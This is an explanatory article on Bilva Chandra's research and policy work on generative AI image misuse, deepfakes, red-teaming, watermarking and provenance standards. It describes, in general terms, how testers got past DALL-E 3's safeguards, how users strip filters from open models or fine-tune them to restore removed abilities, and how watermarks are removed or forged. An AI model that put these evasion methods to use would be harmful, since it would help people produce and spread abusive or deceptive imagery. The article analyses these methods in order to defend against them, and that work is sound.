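# Bilva Chandra on generative AI misuse, deepfakes and AI policy

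## Who Bilva Chandra is and what she has worked on

Bilva Chandra works on the misuse of generative AI, systems that produce images, video, audio or text on request. She has worked on this at technology companies, at a research institute and in the US government. Much of her writing is about how people can know which images to trust when anyone can make a convincing fake, and what companies and regulators could do to help them.

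Three documents from 2024 set out this work. In March, RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, published Chandra's *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (the image paper). In April, it published *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses* (the information-integrity paper), by RAND researcher Todd Helmus and Chandra. In November, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science and technical standards, published the technical report *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*.

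### Career

Chandra has a master's degree in security studies, and LinkedIn is the earliest employer listed in her published biographies. In the author note at the end of her image paper, RAND credits her with leading LinkedIn's work on disinformation, influence operations and election integrity. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert attempt to shape public opinion, often by a state. Disinformation, or falsehoods spread to deceive, is one of its tools. In its speaker profile, *Bilva Chandra*, the International Journalism Festival describes her as working on LinkedIn's cyber threat team against hostile state actors. The two descriptions are compatible because fake accounts run by a state are both a security problem and an information problem.

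Technology companies call this work trust and safety. The staff who do it write the rules on what users may post or generate, build tools to catch violations and decide the hard cases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Hosts Trust & Safety Roundtable at AI Expo*, Lauren Wagner, who once did such work at a social media company, said that individuals were making content policy decisions for billions of people, with little transparency about how or why. Another speaker worried that layoffs were shrinking the field and wanted skills that people could take from one organisation to another, as Chandra has done with some of hers.

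At OpenAI, her work shifted from user posts to AI-generated images. According to RAND's biographical note, she led product safety efforts for DALL-E, the company's image generator. The International Journalism Festival also lists product safety work on DALL-E. Neither biography gives dates for her jobs at OpenAI and LinkedIn or specifies which version of DALL-E she worked on, but both jobs preceded her RAND fellowship, which ended in December 2023. She had therefore worked on DALL-E before she criticized DALL-E 3, whose safety documentation OpenAI published in October 2023, but the biographies do not show that she worked on that version.

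She was a Technology and Security Policy fellow at RAND, whose centre of that name studies how powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses change international competition and threats. After the fellowship she became senior AI policy adviser at NIST, according to RAND's note. Her published biographies list no post at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and she is not on its full staff list as of 2 October 2023, two months before she left RAND (OSTP, 2023).

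NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up for AI testing and guidance after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Synthetic media was an early priority there, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024), which covered a panel discussion with Elizabeth Kelly, who had become the institute's first director that February. The institute later asked outside researchers for ideas on reducing the risks of synthetic content, with special interest in the risks outlined in NIST's own report. Chandra led the institute's synthetic media workstream, according to the festival profile. The biographies do not make clear whether this was the advisory post under another description or a second job that followed it.

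She then went to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The festival profile gives her title there as head of responsibility research for frontier multimodal models, which handle several kinds of media at once. Her work also covers world models such as Genie 3, which generate environments that a user can move around in. She studies the effects of these new abilities and brings teams from across the company together on the risks. The profile is undated, but it mentions Genie 3, so it is no older than August 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that model. It doesn't show whether she still held the post in late 2026.

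She is also a fellow of the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit that wants citizens' assemblies and other forms of representative deliberation to play a part in decisions about AI.

### Who wrote what

The image paper is the best guide to Chandra's own views, because she is its only author and argues for particular policies in it. She argues that filters and content moderation cannot make image generators safe, so the United States should focus on what she calls content authenticity, which means making information about an image's origin, context and authorship available to viewers. The paper is an expert's argument based on press investigations, company documents and other people's research, not an experiment, so its factual claims are only as reliable as those sources. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded it. Helmus, Doowan Lee of Trust in Media and Sam Gregory reviewed it. Gregory had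 co-written one of the analyses of provenance (the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content) that Chandra relies on.

Chandra already worked at NIST when her paper appeared on 13 March 2024, and one of its main recommendations would enlarge that agency's role. The paper recommends that NIST must lead US standards on provenance and watermarking. RAND discloses her move in the author note and states that she wrote the paper during her fellowship. Some of the web references carry access dates in late February 2024, so editing continued after she had left RAND. Readers should know about her connection to NIST, but it doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and the executive order had already given NIST much of that role.

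Helmus is listed first on the information-integrity paper, which he and Chandra describe as a brief, high-level review of the threats that generative AI might pose to trustworthy information, with a summary of policies that could reduce them. They write that they avoid recommending specific initiatives and try instead to summarise the strengths and limits of the major proposals. The abstract in RAND's catalogue record sounds bolder, with its promise of "tangible and detailed" solutions, but their own statement of purpose is the safer guide. A proposal's inclusion in the 24-page paper means that they thought it worth describing. It can be attributed to Chandra as her own position only where she argues for it elsewhere, as she does for several in the image paper.

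NIST's records differ on who wrote its report. The title page names no authors. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanks ten staff members and guest researchers for their comments and contributions, with Chandra first and Jesse Dunietz second. NIST's publications catalogue has two records for the report. One lists six authors, Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024), and the other lists three, Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts (2024). Chandra is first in both. Neither the acknowledgments nor the six-name record is in alphabetical order, so her place there probably reflects a leading part in the work.

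NIST wrote the report to carry out an assignment in the executive order, which called for an account of existing methods for authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content, so it is not necessarily a statement of her opinions. According to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, the agency released a draft on 29 April and took public comments until 2 June. An editorial board approved the final text in November, and the AI Safety Institute announced it on the 20th as its first guidance on synthetic content, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The report also differs in tone from the image paper, in which Chandra writes that NIST and the Federal Trade Commission "must" take particular actions. The report surveys techniques and treats regulation as largely outside its scope.

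### Synthetic content and the harms it can do

"Synthetic content" is the broadest term in this literature. NIST uses the executive order's definition, which is information, whether images, video, audio or text, that has been "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI". Taken literally, this would include a photograph heavily reworked in ordinary editing software without any AI. NIST therefore focuses on content that an AI system has generated or changed in a way that meaningfully affects how people interpret it. It adds that much synthetic content is not inherently harmful.

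The American Prospect (2026) defines deepfakes as hyperrealistic audio, video or photographs of a person saying or doing something that did not occur. Chandra dates the more deliberate debate about them to 2017, when a Reddit user used an open-source machine-learning library from Google to put faces onto pornographic footage and posted the results. Many of the images that worry Chandra fall outside this definition because they don't depict a real person. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, for example, AI-generated pictures circulated of Israeli crowds marching in support of their government and of Gazan children amid explosions, rarely with any label. The people in such pictures may not exist, and the deception is about an event.

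Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The category is older than generative AI and includes real photographs, such as those leaked by a former partner. Helmus and Chandra use the term "nonconsensual pornographic deepfake", which covers only synthetic images. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a separate category, and Chandra and NIST both include AI-generated images in it too.

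NIST separates these harms into those that fall on particular individuals, such as intimate images of a real person, and those that spread across society, such as disinformation. The distinction matters for any remedy. A label that exposes a picture as fake can help a voter, but it may do little for a woman whose face appears in a pornographic image, because the humiliation does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. Chandra also expects authenticity measures to do less against NCII than against other harms, and writes that its victims also need legal recourse against the people who make and distribute it.

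### How a prompt becomes a picture

Chandra begins her history of AI images with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One generates images and the other scores them, and over many rounds the first learns to produce images that score higher. In February 2019 an Uber engineer used a GAN to make ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a website that showed realistic portraits of people who had never lived. Chandra saw an obvious use for such faces in scams, but visitors to this type of site couldn't request a particular picture by describing it.

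Diffusion models changed that, and they also produced better and more varied images. DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the generators that Chandra discusses most, belong to this family. For the method she cites a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts by spoiling real images. The program takes a picture, x₀, and mixes in a growing amount of Gaussian noise, random values that follow a bell curve. After t steps the spoiled picture is

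x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. At first the picture dominates. By the end almost nothing but static remains. The network receives the spoiled picture and the step number, and has to estimate the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network until the average squared gap between its estimate and the true noise is small.

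To generate an image, the system runs the process in reverse, starting from pure static. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, up to a thousand times in the original version, until a clean image is left. In ordinary use, the system takes no photograph as input. Its information about faces or streets is stored in the settings the network acquired during training, and different static produces a different picture. Chandra's summary compresses the two phases into one sentence, which could give the impression that the model adds noise to a particular training photograph and then restores it in altered form.

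Chandra names CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) as the milestone in text-image encoders. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers, so that a matching caption and picture get similar lists. In a text-to-image model, an encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers of this kind, and the denoising network uses them at each step to turn static into an image that fits the prompt.

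A person with no skill in drawing or photo editing can get a plausible picture of an event that never happened by typing one sentence. A developer who wants to stop certain pictures can act on the images the model learns from, the prompt, or the finished picture before the user sees it.

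## Why safeguards on image generators fail, and what testing can show

Chandra gives reasons why these interventions, even combined, cannot make an image generator entirely safe. The reasons concern the training data, how models combine what they have learned, the release of open models, and the filters companies put around a finished system.

Read literally, her claim is modest, because hardly anyone believes that a filter catches everything. A safeguard that stops nine in ten harmful pictures is still worth having, and she seems to agree, since she wants developers to treat safety as a first principle from the training data onward. Her conclusion that content authenticity should come first depends on the stronger claim that enough damaging pictures get through to make other measures more valuable. She supports that claim with examples but gives no figures on how many harmful images any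 safeguard stops.

### Training data

Image generators learn from pictures that developers scrape from the internet, and they reproduce its imbalances. Chandra writes that the internet has far more sexualised images of women than of men, and far more pictures of men than of women as doctors or engineers. She also cites a 2023 experiment by the news site Rest of World, in which Midjourney mainly produced images of a man in a sombrero when prompted for a "Mexican person". Such stereotypes are harmful, but they don't show that developers can't keep prohibited material out.

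LAION-5B is better evidence for that. It is a public collection of images paired with text, which its developers assembled from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other generators. Chandra cites a December 2023 investigation in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of confirmed CSAM images in the collection. NIST says that the LAION developers had tried to remove sexually explicit and harmful content, and that a model is more likely to be able to produce CSAM if its training data contains it.

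An invented example shows why filtering is so hard at this scale. Suppose a collection has a billion harmless pictures and 10,000 prohibited ones, and a filter judges 99 percent of each group correctly. It removes 9,900 prohibited pictures and misses 100, but it also discards ten million harmless ones, about a thousand for every prohibited picture it catches. A stricter setting would catch more of the remaining 100 but would also discard more harmless ones, and NIST cites research suggesting that large-scale filtering can make the generated images worse.

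Human reviewers make mistakes too. NIST cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age, a bias that could affect how reviewers label pictures of children. A developer could train only on vetted material, such as licensed stock photographs and works in the public domain. NIST says this could be expensive and may not be enough for the larger diffusion models.

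Even a perfect filter would not prevent all misuse, because models can combine harmless concepts. Chandra describes a model that has learned how bodies look in swimwear from beach photographs and how children look from pictures of school and play. Without further safeguards, she writes, a determined user could probably get it to produce a sexualised picture of a child. NIST calls this ability compositional generation and adds that a model could also make a sexual image of a real adult who appears only fully clothed in its training data.

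This is the best of her arguments, because the same ability makes a generator useful to people who want pictures of scenes nobody has photographed. But the argument shows only that prevention would make a generator less useful, not that it is impossible. A developer could leave one kind of picture out of the training data, for instance by removing nearly all pictures of children, and the model would have less to combine. Chandra expects most developers to keep both kinds for the sake of quality, but that is a commercial choice, and a regulator could press them to choose differently.

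### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. The filters for prompts and finished pictures are often programs separate from the model, so users can leave them out. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen images) to restore abilities that the developer tried to remove.

Chandra writes that after Stable Diffusion became openly available in 2022, a community called Unstable Diffusion used it with weaker safeguards to make sexual content. She also cites reporting by the news site 404 Media on CivitAI, where users could browse thousands of models. By her account, CivitAI made it easier to produce nonconsensual pornography and synthetic CSAM.

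Supporters of open models answer that wider access lets more researchers find faults and improve safety, as Chandra acknowledges. The LAION-5B case supports their argument more than she allows. She lists it among the harms of openness, but the Stanford investigators could examine the dataset because it was public, whereas outsiders can't examine a company's private training data. Closed systems are hard to check in other ways too. NIST found little public information on how developers train their output filters or what those filters block.

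Her examples show that people remove safeguards from open models and use the results for abuse, but not how much of that abuse would have happened anyway or how it compares with the benefits to research. Developers can't recall the copies people already have, so restricting open release would mostly affect future models. Openness also weakens the remedy she prefers, since a person who can remove a filter can often also remove the step that adds a watermark.

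### Keyword blocks and classifiers

A keyword block rejects any prompt that contains a word on a list. Bing's image generator, which ran on DALL-E 3, blocked "twin towers" to prevent harmful depictions of the September 11 attacks. This also stops someone who wants a picture for a memorial, and it misses prompts that describe the scene in other words. Chandra calls keyword blocking "at best a piecemeal solution". In one example, she mistakenly writes that Stable Diffusion blocked words for the human reproductive system, but the headline of the article she cites names Midjourney.

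Her best-known example is a fake photograph from May 2023 that showed the Pentagon on fire. Bot accounts spread it, and it briefly went viral. Chandra presents this as something that happened despite keyword blocks, but she doesn't identify the generator, so it is unclear whether it had any. The picture is better evidence of a different problem, which is that a generator's filter runs before anyone uses the image. An image of a burning government building could be a still from a thriller, and this one became disinformation when accounts posted it as news.

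Classifiers are more flexible. These programs learn from labelled examples to sort prompts or pictures into categories, and a developer sets the score above which the system refuses. DALL-E 3 had classifiers for both prompts and pictures. Testers still got around its safeguards on disinformation and public figures and obtained realistic pictures of events that never happened, according to Chandra's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. Those results describe a system from October 2023 and don't show how often ordinary users succeeded.

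Chandra concludes that getting content moderation to infer context is "practically an impossible task". That now looks too strong for the context inside a request. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in Genie 4, the successor to Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a Gemini model breaks the user's request into steps and monitors the scene as it develops. Google uses Gemini there to carry out complicated instructions, but a model that can do this could also assess a whole request, whereas a keyword block checks only single words. The prompt and the picture still wouldn't show whether the woman in an uploaded photograph had agreed to the edit, or what caption somebody would add the following week, so better models don't remove this part of the difficulty.

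### Sexual images and the problem of consent

The fifth chapter of the NIST report covers AI-generated CSAM and NCII. Producing or possessing CSAM is generally illegal whatever the circumstances, but an intimate picture of an adult is NCII only if the person did not consent, which the picture rarely shows. A nudity classifier will therefore flag many images that are consensual or depict nobody real.

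NIST sees some use in screening prompts with keyword lists for well-known CSAM terms and, in products that accept uploaded photographs, for requests to undress the person shown. It expects keyword lists to help less with NCII generally. Developers could also show a warning that redirects a person looking for CSAM, a method that researchers have mainly studied in search engines. A classifier on finished pictures gives the developer another chance to intervene, but like the other filters, it is weakened by gaps in its training examples, disputed labels, and abusers who change their behaviour.

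Once a harmful picture exists, platforms can try to stop it from spreading. They use a hash, a short string of characters or bits that a program calculates from a file. An organisation confirms that an image is abusive and puts its hash in a shared database, and platforms compare new uploads with the database without having to exchange the image itself. NIST describes two methods:

- **Cryptographic hashing** finds exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a trivial edit defeats the match.
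- **Perceptual hashing** gives similar-looking pictures similar hashes. A platform can count the positions at which two hashes differ and treat a small number as a match. This copes with compression or a change of brightness, but it sometimes matches unrelated pictures or misses altered ones.

Perceptual hashes carry a privacy risk too. AI models can reconstruct the original image from some of them, so a leaked database could expose victims again. The databases also depend on people to decide what belongs in them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, has begun to include reported AI-generated CSAM in its database, but existing rules don't settle some cases, such as a fully synthetic person of uncertain age. For NCII, victims mostly have to identify the images themselves, through services such as StopNCII.org. Reviewers must still check by hand that material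 is labelled accurately, and NIST notes the toll this takes on their mental health.

A law can add to these measures by banning apps made to undress people in photographs. The European Union's ban on such apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. NIST observes that consent is difficult to judge in a widely used generator unless the tool itself is malicious. When an app is made to undress people, a regulator can act on that purpose without having to establish consent for each picture. General image editors are harder to deal with because most of their uses are legitimate and abusive requests look much like ordinary ones. Private copies of open models are even harder to reach.

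The ban fits Chandra's call for legal recourse in NCII cases. It also suggests that her choice between imperfect technical safeguards and authenticity is too narrow for this harm, since a law can remove an easy way to make the picture. It is too early to know how much abuse the ban will prevent.

### What red-teaming can show

Red-teaming means trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. The 2023 executive order, which NIST quotes, defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers adapt each attempt based on how the system responded to the last one. Developers usually want this done before release so they can fix what the testers find.

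Content moderation is the daily work of deciding which prompts and pictures from real users to allow. Red-teamers don't run the moderation system, though they may attack it. A benchmark evaluation measures a model's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts, scored in a fixed way, so that developers can compare models or track one model over time. A red team can discover a failure that nobody thought to put in the benchmark, but its success rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary use goes wrong.

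Neither method can prove a generator safe. If a system passes all n benchmark prompts drawn at random from real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 prompts, that is one in a thousand, which would allow up to a thousand harmful pictures a day on a system that gets a million daily requests. People who want prohibited images don't choose their prompts at random, so their success rate could be much higher.

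NIST suggests a minimal test for CSAM and NCII, in which developers collect prompts that people are known to have used for abuse and check how the system responds. This is closer to a benchmark than to an open-ended search, and NIST warns that such testing tends to find known weaknesses rather than new ones. NIST also suggests pairing red teams, which find faults, with "blue teams" that build defences. Smaller developers may not be able to afford this.

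Testing for CSAM has a legal obstacle that other red-teaming lacks, because a successful test may create the illegal material. In November 2024, NIST wrote that companies had no legal immunity for such work. Developers may therefore be unable to test their safeguards in the most direct way.

Compositional generation may offer a way around this. Testers could check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content, whether it can produce realistic pictures of children, and whether it combines unrelated concepts well. If it can do all three, they could infer the dangerous ability without producing an illegal image. NIST treats the reliability of this inference as an open research question. The method also tests the model's abilities more than its filters, which might block the combined request even if the model could fulfil it.

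### From pictures to interactive worlds

World models give testers more to cover, because the user keeps influencing the output after the first prompt. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds from a text description and runs them at 24 frames per second, according to the company's announcement, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). The model calculates each frame from the earlier ones and the user's actions. The user can also type instructions during a session to change the weather or add characters.

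Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that the model's "open-ended and real-time capabilities" create new challenges for safety, but they don't list particular misuses. Some difficulties follow from the design. The model generates 24 frames per second, so a filter that checked every frame before the user saw it would have about 42 milliseconds per frame and 1,440 frames to check each minute. A filter that checked only the opening prompt would miss whatever the user added later. Testers would have to try sequences of actions as well as single requests.

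The company said it had worked on these risks with its Responsible Development & Innovation Team, and it first gave access to a small group of academics and creators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter thank Chandra, among dozens of colleagues, for "invaluable partnership in developing and refining key components" of the project. They don't specify her contribution, and the credit doesn't show that she wrote or endorsed the company's safety statements. Her image paper predates Genie 3 and doesn't discuss interactive worlds or how companies should protect the weights of their most advanced models, the stored numbers that make up a trained system. Other RAND researchers cover weight security.

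Google released Genie 3 to the public on 29 January 2026 through a web app called Project Genie. It had demonstrated two earlier versions without releasing them, according to Starling Lab (2026). Access began with adult subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States, according to the company's announcement, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). Google limited each generation to 60 seconds and left out the instructions that change a world during a session. Both limits reduce what a user can do, but the company presented them as limitations of an early prototype. Under the heading "How we're building responsibly", Rivas, Breece and Chambers discuss realism, control and length but describe no safeguards against misuse.

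Users of Project Genie could upload their own images and download videos of the worlds they made. Uploads raise the same question of consent as photo editing, and a downloaded video can circulate without any sign that it came from an interactive simulation. Google later announced an extension to real locations from Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. A convincing simulation of a real street could make a fictitious event there more believable, just as the Pentagon picture made one more believable with a single image.

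Google followed with Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, announcing more natural human motion and built-in sound (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Gangwar reports that characters can talk to each other and that users can add new people to a scene while it runs. Google again started with trusted testers. It has since opened the model to eligible AI Ultra subscribers and to developers, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page.

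On that page, Google DeepMind says Genie 4 has "strict safety guardrails" and that staff conducted rigorous internal evaluations to prevent harmful content. It also says all video and audio from the model carries SynthID, the company's imperceptible watermark. The section on responsibility includes no failure rates or description of the tests, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the evaluators used a fixed set of prompts or tried to steer a running world into situations the guardrails weren't designed for.

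## Provenance, watermarks and detection

Filters and red-teaming will always let some harmful pictures through, so Chandra argues that viewers need reliable information about where an image came from. Someone who sees a picture online should be able to find out who made it, with which tools, and how it changed afterwards, so they can decide how much to believe it. The same information would help photographers when people dismiss their real pictures as AI-generated.

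Chandra writes that research on whether provenance information affects users' trust is "not conclusive". She expects this information to help least with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whose victims also need legal recourse. She still thinks it could help debunk realistic fakes and deter abusers from using tools that mark their output.

NIST is more doubtful about provenance labels for sexual images, having found little evidence on whether they reduce the harm from AI-generated NCII or CSAM. Provenance could help investigators distinguish synthetic CSAM from photographs of real victims, but offenders could exploit this by adding a false AI mark to a photograph of real abuse.

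### Watermarks

A watermark is information embedded in the content itself. Chandra sometimes uses the word for metadata too, but NIST distinguishes the two, and they fail in different ways. A visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, can be read without special software, but anyone can crop it out. A covert watermark is a change that is too small for people to notice but that a matching detector can find.

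The simplest covert method hides a message in an image's pixel values. Each pixel typically has a value from 0 to 255 for each colour, and a program can change the last binary digit of chosen pixels, so that 200 becomes 201. A detector given the locations of those pixels can recover the message. Compression and cropping easily destroy this kind of mark. Sturdier methods spread the signal across the whole picture, for example by adjusting the balance between coarse and fine patterns or by hiding a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. SynthID uses machine learning to insert its mark.

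A watermark can change an image only so much before the image looks worse. Within that limit, a designer can repeat a short message many times, which helps it survive damage, or store a longer message that is easier to destroy. A very durable watermark may therefore record little more than which system made the image.

Attackers can remove many of these marks. In one method NIST describes, they add enough noise to destroy the watermark, then use a denoising program to rebuild a clean picture. Researchers have proved that this works against any watermark that keeps the pixels close to those of an unmarked original. The proof doesn't cover marks added at the start of generation, but researchers have removed some of those too. Attackers can also forge a watermark on a real photograph to make it look synthetic.

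Developers then have to decide who may use the detector. If anyone can use it, attackers can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. If only the developer can, the public has to trust the developer's answer and may need a different service for each company's images.

Ordinary handling threatens the best watermarks less. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites an October 2025 paper in which DeepMind researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners. Under the worst alteration they tried, the detector found 99.72 percent of marks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, while the next best method found 83.37 percent. The developer ran this test itself, and the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who designs a removal method for this particular mark.

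### Signed metadata and hashes

Metadata is descriptive information that travels with a file, such as the date and camera model, and anyone can edit it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Intel and Microsoft, publishes an open standard that makes such edits detectable.

Software that follows the standard computes a cryptographic hash of the image and stores it with statements about the image's origin and editing in a record called a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. The viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash. If anyone has changed a pixel or a word of the manifest, the check fails. A certificate ties the key to a named signer, and C2PA keeps a list of certificate issuers it trusts.

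A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nothing has changed since, but not that the record is true. NIST points out that a camera may sign a photograph that its built-in AI has already altered. A thief who extracts the camera's key could also use it to sign anything. NIST found that the main evaluation of C2PA was the coalition's own study of possible harms, and called for quantitative tests of the benefits.

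Hashes can sometimes recover a missing manifest. A company could store the manifest in a database under the image's perceptual hash, and a viewer's software could hash the image and look up the manifest. The software could also look it up using an identification number in a covert watermark. NIST wrote in 2024 that such databases were not yet widespread. Chandra sees hashing as more useful for confirmed abuse than for images in general, because somebody has to register a picture before anyone can match it.

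### Following one image

Suppose a user asks a generator for a picture of a flooded railway station. The generator supports C2PA, so it signs a manifest that records the tool and the time, and it puts a covert watermark in the pixels. A viewer who opens the file in software that reads C2PA learns that the picture is synthetic, which tool made it, and that nobody has altered it since.

The user then adds a stranded crowd in an editor that doesn't support C2PA. Chandra uses a case like this to show the problem with partial adoption, since the metadata records the picture's origin but not the edit. If the editor keeps the old manifest, the hash no longer matches, so a viewer can tell that the picture probably began as an AI image and that somebody changed the file, but not what they changed. If the editor discards the manifest, only the watermark is left.

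Next, the user posts the picture on a platform that strips metadata, as most platforms did when Chandra wrote. Platforms do this largely for privacy, because metadata can reveal where a person took a photograph. Viewers see a picture with no credentials, like most real photographs online. A suspicious viewer could try a watermark detector, but would have to guess which company's detector to use. They could also search for the original manifest, if the generator's owner has stored a copy.

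Finally, somebody shares a screenshot, which is a new file, so any metadata in it describes the screenshot. The cryptographic hash no longer matches, although a perceptual hash might. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google DeepMind designed SynthID to survive screenshots, so such a watermark could still show that the picture is AI-generated. If the detector finds no watermark, the viewer has learned very little, because the picture could be a photograph, it could come from a generator that adds no watermark, or the edits could have damaged the mark.

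NIST suggests using both a manifest and a watermark on the same image, because the manifest holds more information and the watermark is more likely to survive.

### Automated detection

Detectors that look for signs of AI in the picture itself need no cooperation from the picture's creator. The chief executive of Reality Defender, a company that sells such a detector, has argued that this makes detection stronger than provenance. Chandra replies that even an accurate detector gives users only a probability, and they still have to decide what to do with it.

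Most of these detectors are classifiers that pick up traces such as inconsistent shadows, an unusual balance of fine and coarse detail, or the absence of the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves. Compression removes much of the fine detail. Detectors also tend to work best on output from the generators in their training data, so a new generator can make them less accurate.

Chandra's evidence on compression comes from Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023), which tested a detector made by the company Optic. The detector identified all 100 original Midjourney images. It also did well on most real pictures, but wrongly flagged six of 20 competition photographs as AI-generated. When Bellingcat compressed ten of the Midjourney images to between 300 and 500 kilobytes, the detector classified all seven photorealistic ones as real but still recognised the three paintings and drawings.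 Seven pictures are too few for a precise error rate, but a drop from seven correct to none is hard to attribute to chance.

Detectors have improved since 2023, but AI images have also become harder to detect. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The ten specialised image detectors caught an average of 28 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the photographs. The eight general-purpose AI models caught an average of 52 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent.

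Detectors did much better on older benchmarks. One image detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on AI images and on photographs) of 95 percent across eight other collections, but 61 percent on this one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Yu and colleagues selected images whose origin someone had documented, so their sample doesn't represent everything online, but it is close to what a fact-checker deals with.

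General-purpose models also have the advantage of using information beyond the pixels. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. Others relied on the surrounding post. When the researchers cropped captions and other material out of 126 images, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on them fell from 62 to 34 percent.

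Better design can recover some of the lost performance. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) reports an average improvement of 26.87 percent on a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from generated images, after changes to training data, image preparation and other design choices. Compression is still a problem. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated images that contain text, compression hurt the best detector more than any other processing the researchers tried.

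Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many photographs on a platform where most images are real. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 images are AI-made, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the 900,000 photographs. It would flag 95,000 AI images and 45,000 photographs, so about a third of its 140,000 flags would be wrong.

At the average rates of the specialised detectors in Yu and colleagues' test, about four in five flags on this platform would be wrong. At Gemini's rates, about one in five flags would be wrong, but 40,000 AI images would go undetected. A platform that automatically labelled pictures based on these flags would mislabel thousands of real photographs. A fact-checker who treats a flag as a reason to investigate can tolerate far more errors, and NIST also considers these detectors better suited to analysts than to the general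 public.

### Objections to relying on provenance

Provenance depends on people choosing to take part. A propagandist can avoid generators that sign their output, and a small newspaper may not be able to afford the tools. Chandra accepts both points but argues that image generators and social media platforms must at least share a standard, and that labels on trusted content would be useful even if many fakes had none. Such labels work for news organisations that sign their photographs, but less well for pictures from bystanders, who are often the first to photograph a disaster and, as NIST notes, are less likely to have the tools.

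Wider adoption would make the privacy problem worse. Chandra cites a warning by Jacobo Castellanos and Sam Gregory that repressive states could use a framework such as C2PA to make journalists identify themselves. C2PA lets creators remove details from the record, and a picture's signature can identify the camera instead of the photographer. Chandra also wants the whole system to be opt-in. But according to NIST, C2PA can't force toolmakers to follow its privacy advice. A careless or malicious app could record a user's details without consent. A photographer who leaves a picture unsigned for safety could also lose credibility if audiences come to expect a signature.

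Real photographs can also mislead. An old picture of a bombed street with a new caption contains nothing AI-generated, and valid credentials might make the caption more believable. Provenance has an advantage over detection here because a signed date or place can contradict the caption. This works only if the device recorded those details, the platform kept them and the viewer checks them. Provenance can't help with the huge number of older photographs that have no signature.

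Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. If people get used to labels on AI pictures, they may assume that a picture without one is real. Labels on authentic photographs would instead encourage people to assume that unlabelled pictures are fake. Chandra wants information about both kinds of image, which leaves viewers unsure whether a picture with no label is real. NIST suggests that missing provenance could become informative once provenance is widespread, but for now most real photographs lack it too.

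In a study that NIST summarises, researchers compared people's trust in honest and manipulated media with and without provenance information. The information lowered trust in manipulated media. But when the researchers marked this information as incomplete or falsified, participants trusted the content less than if they had seen no provenance information, even when the content was honest. NIST gives no sample size or effect sizes, so how large the problem is remains unclear from its summary. An honest photographer who crops a signed picture in an editor without C2PA support could break its provenance record, and people might then trust the picture less than if it had never had one.

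### The order behind the NIST report

The NIST report is broad because Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order behind it, covered authentication, labelling and detection as well as ways to prevent AI-generated CSAM and NCII and to test the software involved. NIST concluded that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years from widespread deployment on mobile devices. That conclusion is more cautious than Chandra's image paper, which ends by predicting that efforts centred on trust and authenticity will be the most sustainable. But it supports her request in the same paper for NIST to test possible standards with companies before Congress writes them into law.

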